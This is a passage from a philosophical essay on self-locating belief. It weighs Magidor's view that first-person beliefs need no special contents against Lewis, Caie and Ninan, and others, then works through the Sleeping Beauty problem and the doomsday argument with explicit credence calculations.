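This does not yet refute Magidor, because people can think of the same thing in different ways without being confused, even when "I" plays no part. Suppose two astronomers believe the same singular propositions about Venus, but one knows it only as Hesperus and the other only as Phosphorus. Neither is mistaken, yet one looks for it at dusk and the other at dawn. A theory that explains this difference by how they think of Venus can explain the gods' difference in the same way. The comparison fails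 in one respect, because each astronomer could learn the other's name for the planet, but neither god could learn to think of the other as "I". The case of the well-informed gods is therefore only as strong an objection as the argument about sharing.

### What a complete book leaves out

Exceptionalists can concede that the classic examples are Frege cases and appeal instead to pure de se ignorance, where thinkers have only their own position left to discover. Morgan cites James Shaw as a recent defender of this approach. Torre and Weber's argument about objective information provides an example of such ignorance.

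Two people begin with no knowledge of their world. Each then reads a book containing all the objective truths about it, those that hold equally for everyone. One reader is left-handed and the other is not, but neither can work out from the book whether they are left-handed. Both started with the same knowledge and read the same book, so it would be odd if one could rationally conclude "I am left-handed" and the other could rationally conclude the opposite. If they reason alike, either both will conclude that they are left-handed, and one will be wrong, or neither will.

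Gottlob is better off, because if he reads that the bright object in the evening sky is also the bright object in the morning sky, he can conclude that Hesperus is Phosphorus, even if the book uses neither name. According to Torre and Weber, objective information can always resolve a Frege case of this sort, but readers cannot learn from it who they are.

A sceptic can first question whether Gottlob's case is typical. Gottlob can use the book only if his names stand for descriptions that appear in it, and Torre and Weber admit that names often don't. People think of someone as the man *I* met in the shop this morning, and in a world made of two exactly similar halves, no impersonal description would fit only him. Torre and Weber conclude that many Frege cases already involve beliefs about oneself. Someone who doubts that names stand for any descriptions at all can draw a different conclusion.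 However many facts about Venus a book contains, a reader still has to recognise that the thing she thinks of as Phosphorus is the thing the book describes, just as she has to recognise that the person she thinks of as "I" is a person the book describes.

The sceptic can also say that the left-handed reader is not missing any content. If her name is Anna and the book says that Anna is left-handed, she believes a proposition that is true just when she is left-handed, but she believes it under the name "Anna" and not as "I". Torre and Weber assume that, on the traditional theory, anyone who knows all the objective truths should be able to infer every truth she can grasp. A theorist who uses guises will reject that assumption, because a person who believes a proposition under one guise cannot always infer it under another.

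Of the examples of ignorance, the two gods case best supports exceptionalism, because learning more facts usually resolves a Frege puzzle but does not resolve this one. It is good evidence that people come to have "I" beliefs in a distinctive way, but Magidor can accept that without giving those beliefs a distinctive kind of content.

### Propositions without properties

Ninan's more recent work gives Magidor some unexpected support. In *First-Person Propositions* (*Philosophers' Imprint*, 2025), Caie and Ninan argue that the contents of belief and knowledge are propositions, which have the same truth value for everyone in a world. Their main argument concerns agreement and communication. Lewis thought these contents were properties.

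If contents are properties, it is hard to say what it takes for two people to agree. Ascribing the same property to themselves is not enough, or Heimson would agree with Hume when each believes that he is Hume. Nor is it enough that one person's belief could never be true while the other's was false. If Marcus also believes that he is Hume, his belief and Heimson's must both be false, since neither man could be Hume, yet they disagree about who Hume is.

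Caie and Ninan then argue that no better definition will save Lewis's theory. When someone tells you something, you should be able to know what you would have to believe in order to agree. Suppose that Lingens, for all he knows, is either Lauben in world *w*₁ or Harold in world *w*₂. He meets Lauben, who believes that he himself is one or the other. Leaving out times, the content of Lauben's belief is

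*p* = {⟨*w*₁, Lauben⟩, ⟨*w*₂, Harold⟩}.

Is there a property *q* such that Lingens can know that he would agree with Lauben by believing *q*?

- If *q* is different from *p*, the answer is no, because Lingens might be Lauben in *w*₁, and Lauben agrees with his own belief only by believing *p*.
- If *q* is *p*, the answer is still no, because Lingens might be Harold in *w*₂. There Harold has the property *p* and Lauben does not, so Harold's belief would be true and Lauben's false, and they would not agree.

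Yet Lauben could surely tell Lingens what he thinks. If contents are propositions, this difficulty doesn't arise, because Lingens agrees with Lauben by believing the same proposition, whoever they are.

Caie and Ninan have a more everyday example than Lauben's strange belief. Lingens knows who he is but not whether he is talking to Lauben or Harold, and the other man says that he is tired. A follower of Lewis would naturally say that Lingens agrees by believing that he is talking to someone tired. Caie and Ninan rule out this answer because they hold that if one belief constitutes agreement with another, it does so necessarily, and Lingens might have been talking to somebody else. Lewis's followers could deny that principle and say that agreement depends on who is talking to whom, so the everyday example is less decisive than the strange one.

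So far this supports Magidor against her main target. But Caie and Ninan do not think the propositions someone believes fully determine their de se beliefs. In an example they take from Stalnaker's later work, Albert is in the kitchen and Boris is in the basement, and each knows who and where both of them are. The two men believe the same propositions, but only Albert believes that he himself is in the kitchen, so something besides the propositions must account for the difference.

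Caie and Ninan's simpler proposal adds only the identity of the believer. Albert's belief that he himself is in the kitchen is just his belief in the proposition that Albert is in the kitchen. Boris believes that proposition too, but he is not Albert. This would suit a sceptic, since it needs no special contents. Its drawback is that nobody could fail to know who he is. Caie and Ninan consider only idealised thinkers, who believe all necessary truths. Lingens would therefore believe the necessary truth that Lingens is Lingens, and so would already know that he was Lingens.

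They prefer a proposal with more propositions. Each person has a first-personal way of thinking, which they write as *I* with a subscript, and there are propositions about whom it picks out. In a world with only Alf and Bert, there are two consistent possibilities:

*I*_Alf = Alf and *I*_Bert = Bert, or *I*_Alf = Bert and *I*_Bert = Alf.

Both possibilities are compatible with every ordinary description of the world, so the gods can know all the ordinary propositions without knowing which possibility is actual. Premise 1 of Lewis's argument is therefore false. The proposal also deals with Heimson. He believes that *I*_Heimson = Hume, which is false but possible. His belief conflicts with Hume's belief that *I*_Hume = Hume, so the two men do not believe the same thing.

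Magidor could welcome both results, but they require a new class of propositions that Caie and Ninan introduce specifically to explain first-person belief. Her thesis was that de se beliefs require no special amendment, and adding these propositions looks like one. To reconcile the proposal with her thesis, she would have to show that beliefs about Hesperus and Phosphorus need additional propositions of the same kind.

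## Sleeping Beauty and the doomsday argument: what changes if Magidor is right

When Lewis made properties the contents of belief, he expected decision theory to change "very little". Decision theory works with credences, which are degrees of belief from 0 to 1, and Lewis spread them over centred worlds instead of possible worlds. Under conditionalization, the usual rule for changing credences, a person's new credence in a claim should equal their old credence in it given the evidence they have learned. This rule causes trouble when time passes, because it never lowers a credence of 1 or raises a credence of 0.

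The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies conditionalization to Perry's professor, who has a meeting at noon. At 11:30 he is certain that it is not noon. On Lewis's theory, the content of this belief is the set of centred worlds whose marked time is not noon. At noon he should give that content a credence of 0, but the rule keeps it at 1 for ever, so he misses his meeting. Conditionalization suits claims whose truth does not change over time, such as the claim that the atomic number of lead is 82.

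If contents have fixed truth values, conditionalization no longer gives the wrong answer about the professor, but it still doesn't explain how he comes to believe that the meeting starts now. At 11:30 he believes of that time that it is not noon, and he can stay certain of this all day. At noon his belief is about a different time. When he then thinks that the meeting starts now, the singular proposition he believes is that it starts at noon. He was certain of that all morning, so only his way of thinking of noon has changed.

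Magidor's thesis is about contents in general, so we have to infer what it implies about credences. That inference matters most in the Sleeping Beauty case.

### One waking or two

Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000) started the philosophical debate. In the problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. The wakings feel exactly alike, and Beauty knows the whole plan. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

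Elga argues that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3. She has three possibilities to consider: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, and tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she should be equally confident in the two tails possibilities, because those wakings feel the same and belong to the same possible world. If she learned instead that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2. The researchers wake her on Monday whatever happens, so they could just as well toss the coin that night, and she would then be considering a fair coin that nobody had tossed yet. Heads and Monday is therefore as likely as tails and Monday, so all three possibilities are equally likely and each gets 1/3.

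Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2. Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday, and only new relevant evidence should change it. When she wakes she learns only that it is Monday or Tuesday, which Lewis took to be irrelevant to the coin. Heads therefore keeps 1/2, and the two tails wakings get 1/4 each. If the researchers then tell her that it is Monday, she rules out tails and Tuesday, and her credence in heads rises to

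(1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

Lewis's answer of 2/3 is hard to accept if the researchers toss the coin on Monday night, because Beauty is then more confident in heads than tails for a fair coin that has not yet been tossed. A third camp, the double halfers, says her confidence in heads should be 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday. They avoid Lewis's 2/3, but only by denying that Beauty should conditionalize on its being Monday.

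Elga accepts that Beauty's credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3 although she gets no new information, by which he means evidence that rules out possible worlds. A sceptic about the de se can question whether she gets no new information, because which worlds her evidence rules out depends on its content.

### What Beauty learns when she wakes

In *Sleeping Beauty's Evidence*, Russell (2020) starts from the idea that Beauty's confidence in heads should match how strongly her evidence supports it. If contents are ordinary propositions, several of these could be her evidence. Since heads and tails are equally likely at the start, the support for heads depends only on how likely the evidence is if the coin landed heads and how likely it is if the coin landed tails.

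| Beauty's evidence | Probability if heads | Probability if tails | New credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty wakes at least once | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Beauty wakes on this day, which is equally likely to be Monday or Tuesday | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Beauty wakes on Monday | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Suppose it is Monday. Then "Beauty wakes on this day" and "Beauty wakes on Monday" express the same singular proposition, since they are about the same person and the same day. Yet Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3 if she learns it in the first way and 1/2 if she learns it in the second. So a sceptic who says that Beauty's evidence is a singular proposition also needs a rule for how her way of thinking of that proposition affects her credence.

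That need also arises for thoughts that aren't about now. Suppose someone tosses a coin and puts a ball in box 1 if it lands heads, or a ball in each of boxes 1 and 2 if it lands tails. Carla picks one of the boxes at random, names it Lucky, opens it and reports that Lucky contains a ball. Anyone who hears this should lower their credence in heads to 1/3. If Lucky is box 1, her report expresses the same singular proposition as "Box 1 contains a ball", which everyone already knew. The two sentences affect credence in heads differently, though neither contains "I" or "now". This is an ordinary Frege case with probabilities, which fits Magidor's view.

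A halfer can object that Beauty's situation differs from Carla's. Carla picked her box at random and it might have been empty, whereas nobody picked a day for Beauty, and she could not have found herself asleep on a Tuesday after heads. The figure of 1/2 in the second row of the table assumes that "this day" might have been a Tuesday after heads. Thirders think it is right to count that possibility and then rule it out, while halfers think it was never a possibility for someone who is awake to ask the question. They can have this dispute with ordinary contents or with centred ones.

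The aim of having accurate credences doesn't settle it either. Builes, in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, measures the inaccuracy of a credence *h* in heads by its squared distance from the truth, (1 − *h*)² if the coin lands heads and *h*² if it lands tails. Beauty might want to minimise her expected total inaccuracy over all her wakings, in which case tails counts twice:

½(1 − *h*)² + ½(2*h*²), which is lowest at *h* = 1/3.

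Or she might want to minimise her expected average inaccuracy per waking:

½(1 − *h*)² + ½*h*², which is lowest at *h* = 1/2.

Builes prefers the average because he thinks rational belief should not depend on whether two wakings belong to the same person. If the researchers woke a perfect duplicate of Beauty on Tuesday instead of Beauty herself, the case would look the same from the inside, but Beauty should then have a credence of 1/2 if her aim is to minimise her own total inaccuracy. This argument is about personal identity and rationality, and a sceptic about the de se could accept or reject it.

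### Thinking of a day in advance

Conditionalization starts from old credences, and on Sunday Beauty has no credence about "this day" as she will think of it when she wakes. She can think about Monday and Tuesday, but she cannot yet single out the waking she will later wonder about. The calculation that gives 1/3 therefore uses a probability she never had.

Weatherson (2011), in *Stalnaker on Sleeping Beauty*, explains a remedy that Robert Stalnaker proposed in 2008. Stalnaker keeps sets of worlds as contents but distinguishes worlds more finely, so that two of them can differ only in which individual or time is which. He also applies this to beliefs that aren't about oneself. Someone who sees a couple kissing may wonder who the woman is, who the man is and when this is happening, and Stalnaker treats all three questions the same way. Weatherson counts this as an advantage over Lewis, and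 it is close to the uniform treatment that Magidor asks for.

Once Beauty is awake, she can think about this very waking and distinguish four possibilities, depending on whether the coin landed heads or tails and whether the waking is on Monday or Tuesday. On Stalnaker's account, she first spreads her credence over all four and then rules out heads-and-Tuesday by ordinary conditionalization. If each possibility starts at 1/4, the remaining three end up at 1/3 each. If heads-and-Tuesday starts at 0 and heads-and-Monday at 1/2, there is nothing to rule out and heads stays at 1/2. So she does learn something new, contrary to what Elga said, but how much this changes her credence in heads depends on her starting credences.

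Stalnaker defends the equal start with the example of Sleeping Ugly, whom the researchers wake on both days however the coin lands. Ugly has no reason to favour any of the four possibilities. Weatherson replies that this doesn't give her a reason to treat them equally, and he gives a different argument for 1/3, in two steps.

1. On Wednesday, when the experiment is over, Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2. All she has learned about the waking she remembers is that it was not a Monday waking after tails, because after tails her last waking was on Tuesday. So beforehand, heads and Monday must have been as likely as tails and Tuesday.
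2. Suppose that on Sunday a time traveller shows Beauty a video of her Monday waking, and she then forgets the visit. While she watches it, her credence in heads is 1/2. When she wakes on Monday, all she has lost is the knowledge that this waking is on Monday. So if she supposes that it is, her credence in heads should be 1/2 again.

The second step works only for the Monday waking. A Tuesday waking is a different event, so Beauty believes different singular propositions about it, and Weatherson leaves open what her credence should be then. On Lewis's theory, she could believe exactly the same things on both days. Ordinary contents therefore allow the right credence to depend on which day it is, which is awkward because Beauty can't tell which day it is and so can't follow advice that depends on it. Weatherson is prepared to accept this because he doubts that people in indistinguishable situations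 must have the same credences.

Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, gives Beauty an earlier moment from which to conditionalize. On both mornings she has a lucid dream in which she knows the plan but not which day it is or whether the researchers will wake her. She assigns probability 1/4 to each of the four combinations of coin result and day. When the researchers wake her that afternoon, she rules out the combination of heads and Tuesday, so her probability for heads becomes 1/3. Ackermans treats the content of "The researchers wake me today" as a proposition with a fixed truth value and takes "today" to pick out the whole day, so Beauty can believe the same proposition before and after waking. Joel Pust has objected that people can entertain such a proposition only at a single moment. Ackermans answers that everyone needs some principle for carrying knowledge from one minute to the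 next, and that such a principle is enough for the argument.

The dream removes the difficulty about Sunday. It also lets Beauty be conscious on a Tuesday when the researchers leave her asleep, which never happens in the original story. Ackermans argues that this makes no difference, because dreaming on both days is no evidence about how the coin landed. This will not satisfy a halfer who thinks the original Beauty could never have experienced that Tuesday.

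### Can "It is Monday" be evidence about a coin?

Titelbaum (2008), in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, argues against what he calls the Relevance-Limiting Thesis, the view that someone who learns only self-locating information should never change a credence in something that isn't self-locating. The thesis is appealing because finding out where one is within a world does not seem to reveal which world is actual.

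Titelbaum compares Beauty's credence in heads on Sunday night, on Monday morning, and on Monday night after the researchers have told her the day. On both nights she knows what day it is and has the same information about the coin, so her credence should be the same. On Monday morning she thinks it might be Tuesday, which would mean that the coin had landed tails. Learning that it is Monday removes that possibility, so her credence in heads must rise between morning and night. It was therefore lower on Monday morning than on Sunday night, although in between she learned only self-locating information. Lewis's own answer also violates the thesis, since he lets her credence rise from 1/2 to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. Double halfers can keep the thesis, but they must reject the step from Monday morning to Monday night.

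A second argument gives an exact figure for Beauty's credence in heads. A friend rolls a die to decide whether to leave her a red paper on Monday and a blue one on Tuesday, or the reverse. If she wakes and sees red, she can think of today as the red-paper day, a description she already understood on Sunday. The probability that she wakes on the red-paper day is 1/2 if the coin landed heads and 1 if it landed tails, so her credence in heads should be 1/3. Because the result is the same if she sees blue, Titelbaum concludes that her credence should already have been 1/3 before she saw the paper, and so should also be 1/3 in the original story.

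A halfer can accept 1/3 with the coloured papers and keep 1/2 without them, as Joseph Halpern's updating rule does. Titelbaum objects that Beauty's credence would then fall below 1/2 as soon as a fly buzzed into the room, unless she was certain that the same thing would happen on her other waking. This is a serious problem for the halfer. It is also useful to the sceptic, because the calculation with the papers contains no "now".

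Someone who rejects special de se contents can still state the Relevance-Limiting Thesis, because Titelbaum attaches credences to sentences and takes no position on what the contents of beliefs are. The sceptic can define self-locating information by the words "I" and "now", or by the corresponding ways of thinking. But the main reason for believing the thesis is then much weaker. If "This waking is on Monday" expresses an ordinary proposition, as Stalnaker thinks, it is true in some worlds and false in others, and there is no general reason why it should be irrelevant to how a coin landed. Magidor's view would remove one reason for answering 1/2, though it would not show that the answer is 1/3.

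### What credences attach to

David Chalmers uses credences to argue that contents cannot consist only of the things and properties that beliefs are about. His *Referentialism and the objects of credence* summarises the argument, which applies to belief as well as to credence. Braun (2016), in *The Objects of Belief and Credence*, replies that Chalmers's objections resemble older ones about belief and that the familiar answers still work. According to Chalmers's *Reply to David Braun's comments on "Probability and Propositions"*, Braun assigns credences to pairs of a guise and a singular proposition. Magidor could adopt such pairs without making an exception for "I" or "now".

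Beauty still needs a rule for updating her credences in these pairs. When the professor thinks of noon as now, he has a pair he did not have at 11:30, so there is no old credence in it for conditionalization to use. Sarah Moss's 2012 theory treats updating as communication between an earlier and a later self. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two selves coordinate their credences in propositions about a particular day, such as that it rains that day, and the later self then works out her remaining credences. This requires every de se belief to be equivalent to an ordinary one, given what the thinker is certain of. Namjoong Kim instead matches Wednesday's credence that it rains today with Thursday's credence that it rained yesterday.

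The encyclopedia reports a general consensus that conditionalization needs amending or supplementing whatever one's theory of content. This helps Magidor because the rule's failure then gives no special support to David Lewis's view, but it also means she can't fix the rule by appealing to ordinary contents. Her thesis does rule out some solutions. In *Credence and self-location*, Peter J. Lewis (2010) proposes that Beauty's credence in the uncentred proposition that the coin landed heads is 1/2, while her credence in the centred proposition that it landed heads and it is Monday is 1/3. He denies that uncentred propositions are a special kind of centred proposition. Someone who thinks there are no centred contents can't split the credences between two kinds of proposition.

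### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed, applies similar reasoning to the human race. Suppose there will be either 200 billion humans in all of history or 200 trillion, and the two totals are equally likely. A woman called Ada learns that she is the 100-billionth human to be born. If she treats herself as a random human, the probability of having exactly that birth rank is 1 in 200 billion on the smaller total and 1 in 200 trillion on the larger. Her rank is a thousand times more likely on the smaller total, so her credence in it should be

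1000 ÷ 1001 ≈ 0.999.

Ada should apparently be almost certain that half of all humans have already been born.

Now suppose Ada's evidence is the singular proposition that Ada is the 100-billionth human. Suppose also that there are *N* possible people, where *N* is at least 200 trillion, and that each of them is equally likely to fill each birth rank. The probability that Ada fills the 100-billionth rank is then 1/*N* whether 200 billion or 200 trillion people are ever born. Her evidence therefore doesn't favour either total, and the probability of the smaller one stays at 1/2.

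This result depends on the assumption about who might have existed and in what order, not on the use of a singular proposition. If Ada was certain to exist and was equally likely to have any of the available ranks, the probability that she is the 100-billionth human is 1 in 200 billion on the smaller total and 1 in 200 trillion on the larger. The same singular proposition then makes the smaller total 0.999 likely again. If instead the history of the world so far had settled that Ada would have this rank, however many people came later, the probability of her rank is 1 on both totals, and the probability of the smaller total is 1/2.

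With *N* possible people, Ada's evidence has two effects that cancel out. Her existence is a thousand times more likely on the larger total, since there are a thousand times as many places for her to fill, but her low rank favours the smaller total by the same factor. Sleeping Beauty has the same structure. Thirders think the fact that Beauty is awake today favours tails, and learning that it is Monday returns the probability of heads to 1/2. Lewis denies that her waking favours tails, so learning that it is Monday raises the probability of heads to 2/3, much as Ada's low rank raises the probability of the smaller total.

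The self-indication assumption is the assumption that one's own existence is evidence for a larger population. Jäger (2021), in *Immortal Beauty*, counts it among the accounts that give Beauty 1/3. It has an unwelcome consequence in Ada's case. If she knew that she existed but not her birth rank, she would have to be 0.999 confident that there will be 200 trillion humans. Builes reports a more extreme example from Hannes Leitgeb, in which physicists have narrowed the options to a universe that expands for ever and one that repeats its history endlessly, each with a chance of 1/2. Leitgeb argues that thirders would have to be certain of the endless repetition, even if its chance were tiny. Many people will find that harder to believe than the doomsday argument.

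A similar dispute arises over multiple universes. Roger White has argued that this universe's permitting life is not evidence that others exist, because their existence would not make this one more likely to permit life. Opponents can answer that we might have existed in another universe, so more universes would have given us more chances to exist. White's argument uses a singular proposition about this universe, and the answer again depends on who might have existed and where.

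Jäger also shows the mistake someone can make by giving up special contents and forgetting the evidence that went with them. Suppose the universe lasts 100 centuries, and you live either in one of them or, through reincarnation, in ten. The probability that you are alive in some particular century is 1/100 on the first hypothesis and 1/10 on the second, which seems to favour reincarnation by ten to one. But you also know that this century is the present one. Given that you are alive in it, the probability that it is present is 1 if you live only once and 1/10 if you live ten times. Multiplying gives 1/100 on both hypotheses, so the evidence doesn't support reincarnation. If your only evidence were the singular proposition that you are alive in that century, it would favour reincarnation by ten to one. Jäger takes the two gods example to show that there is more evidence than that, but adds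 that a theory with singular propositions and guises can represent the extra evidence by including a guise for "now". A sceptic who accepts such guises can therefore do the full calculation without centred contents.
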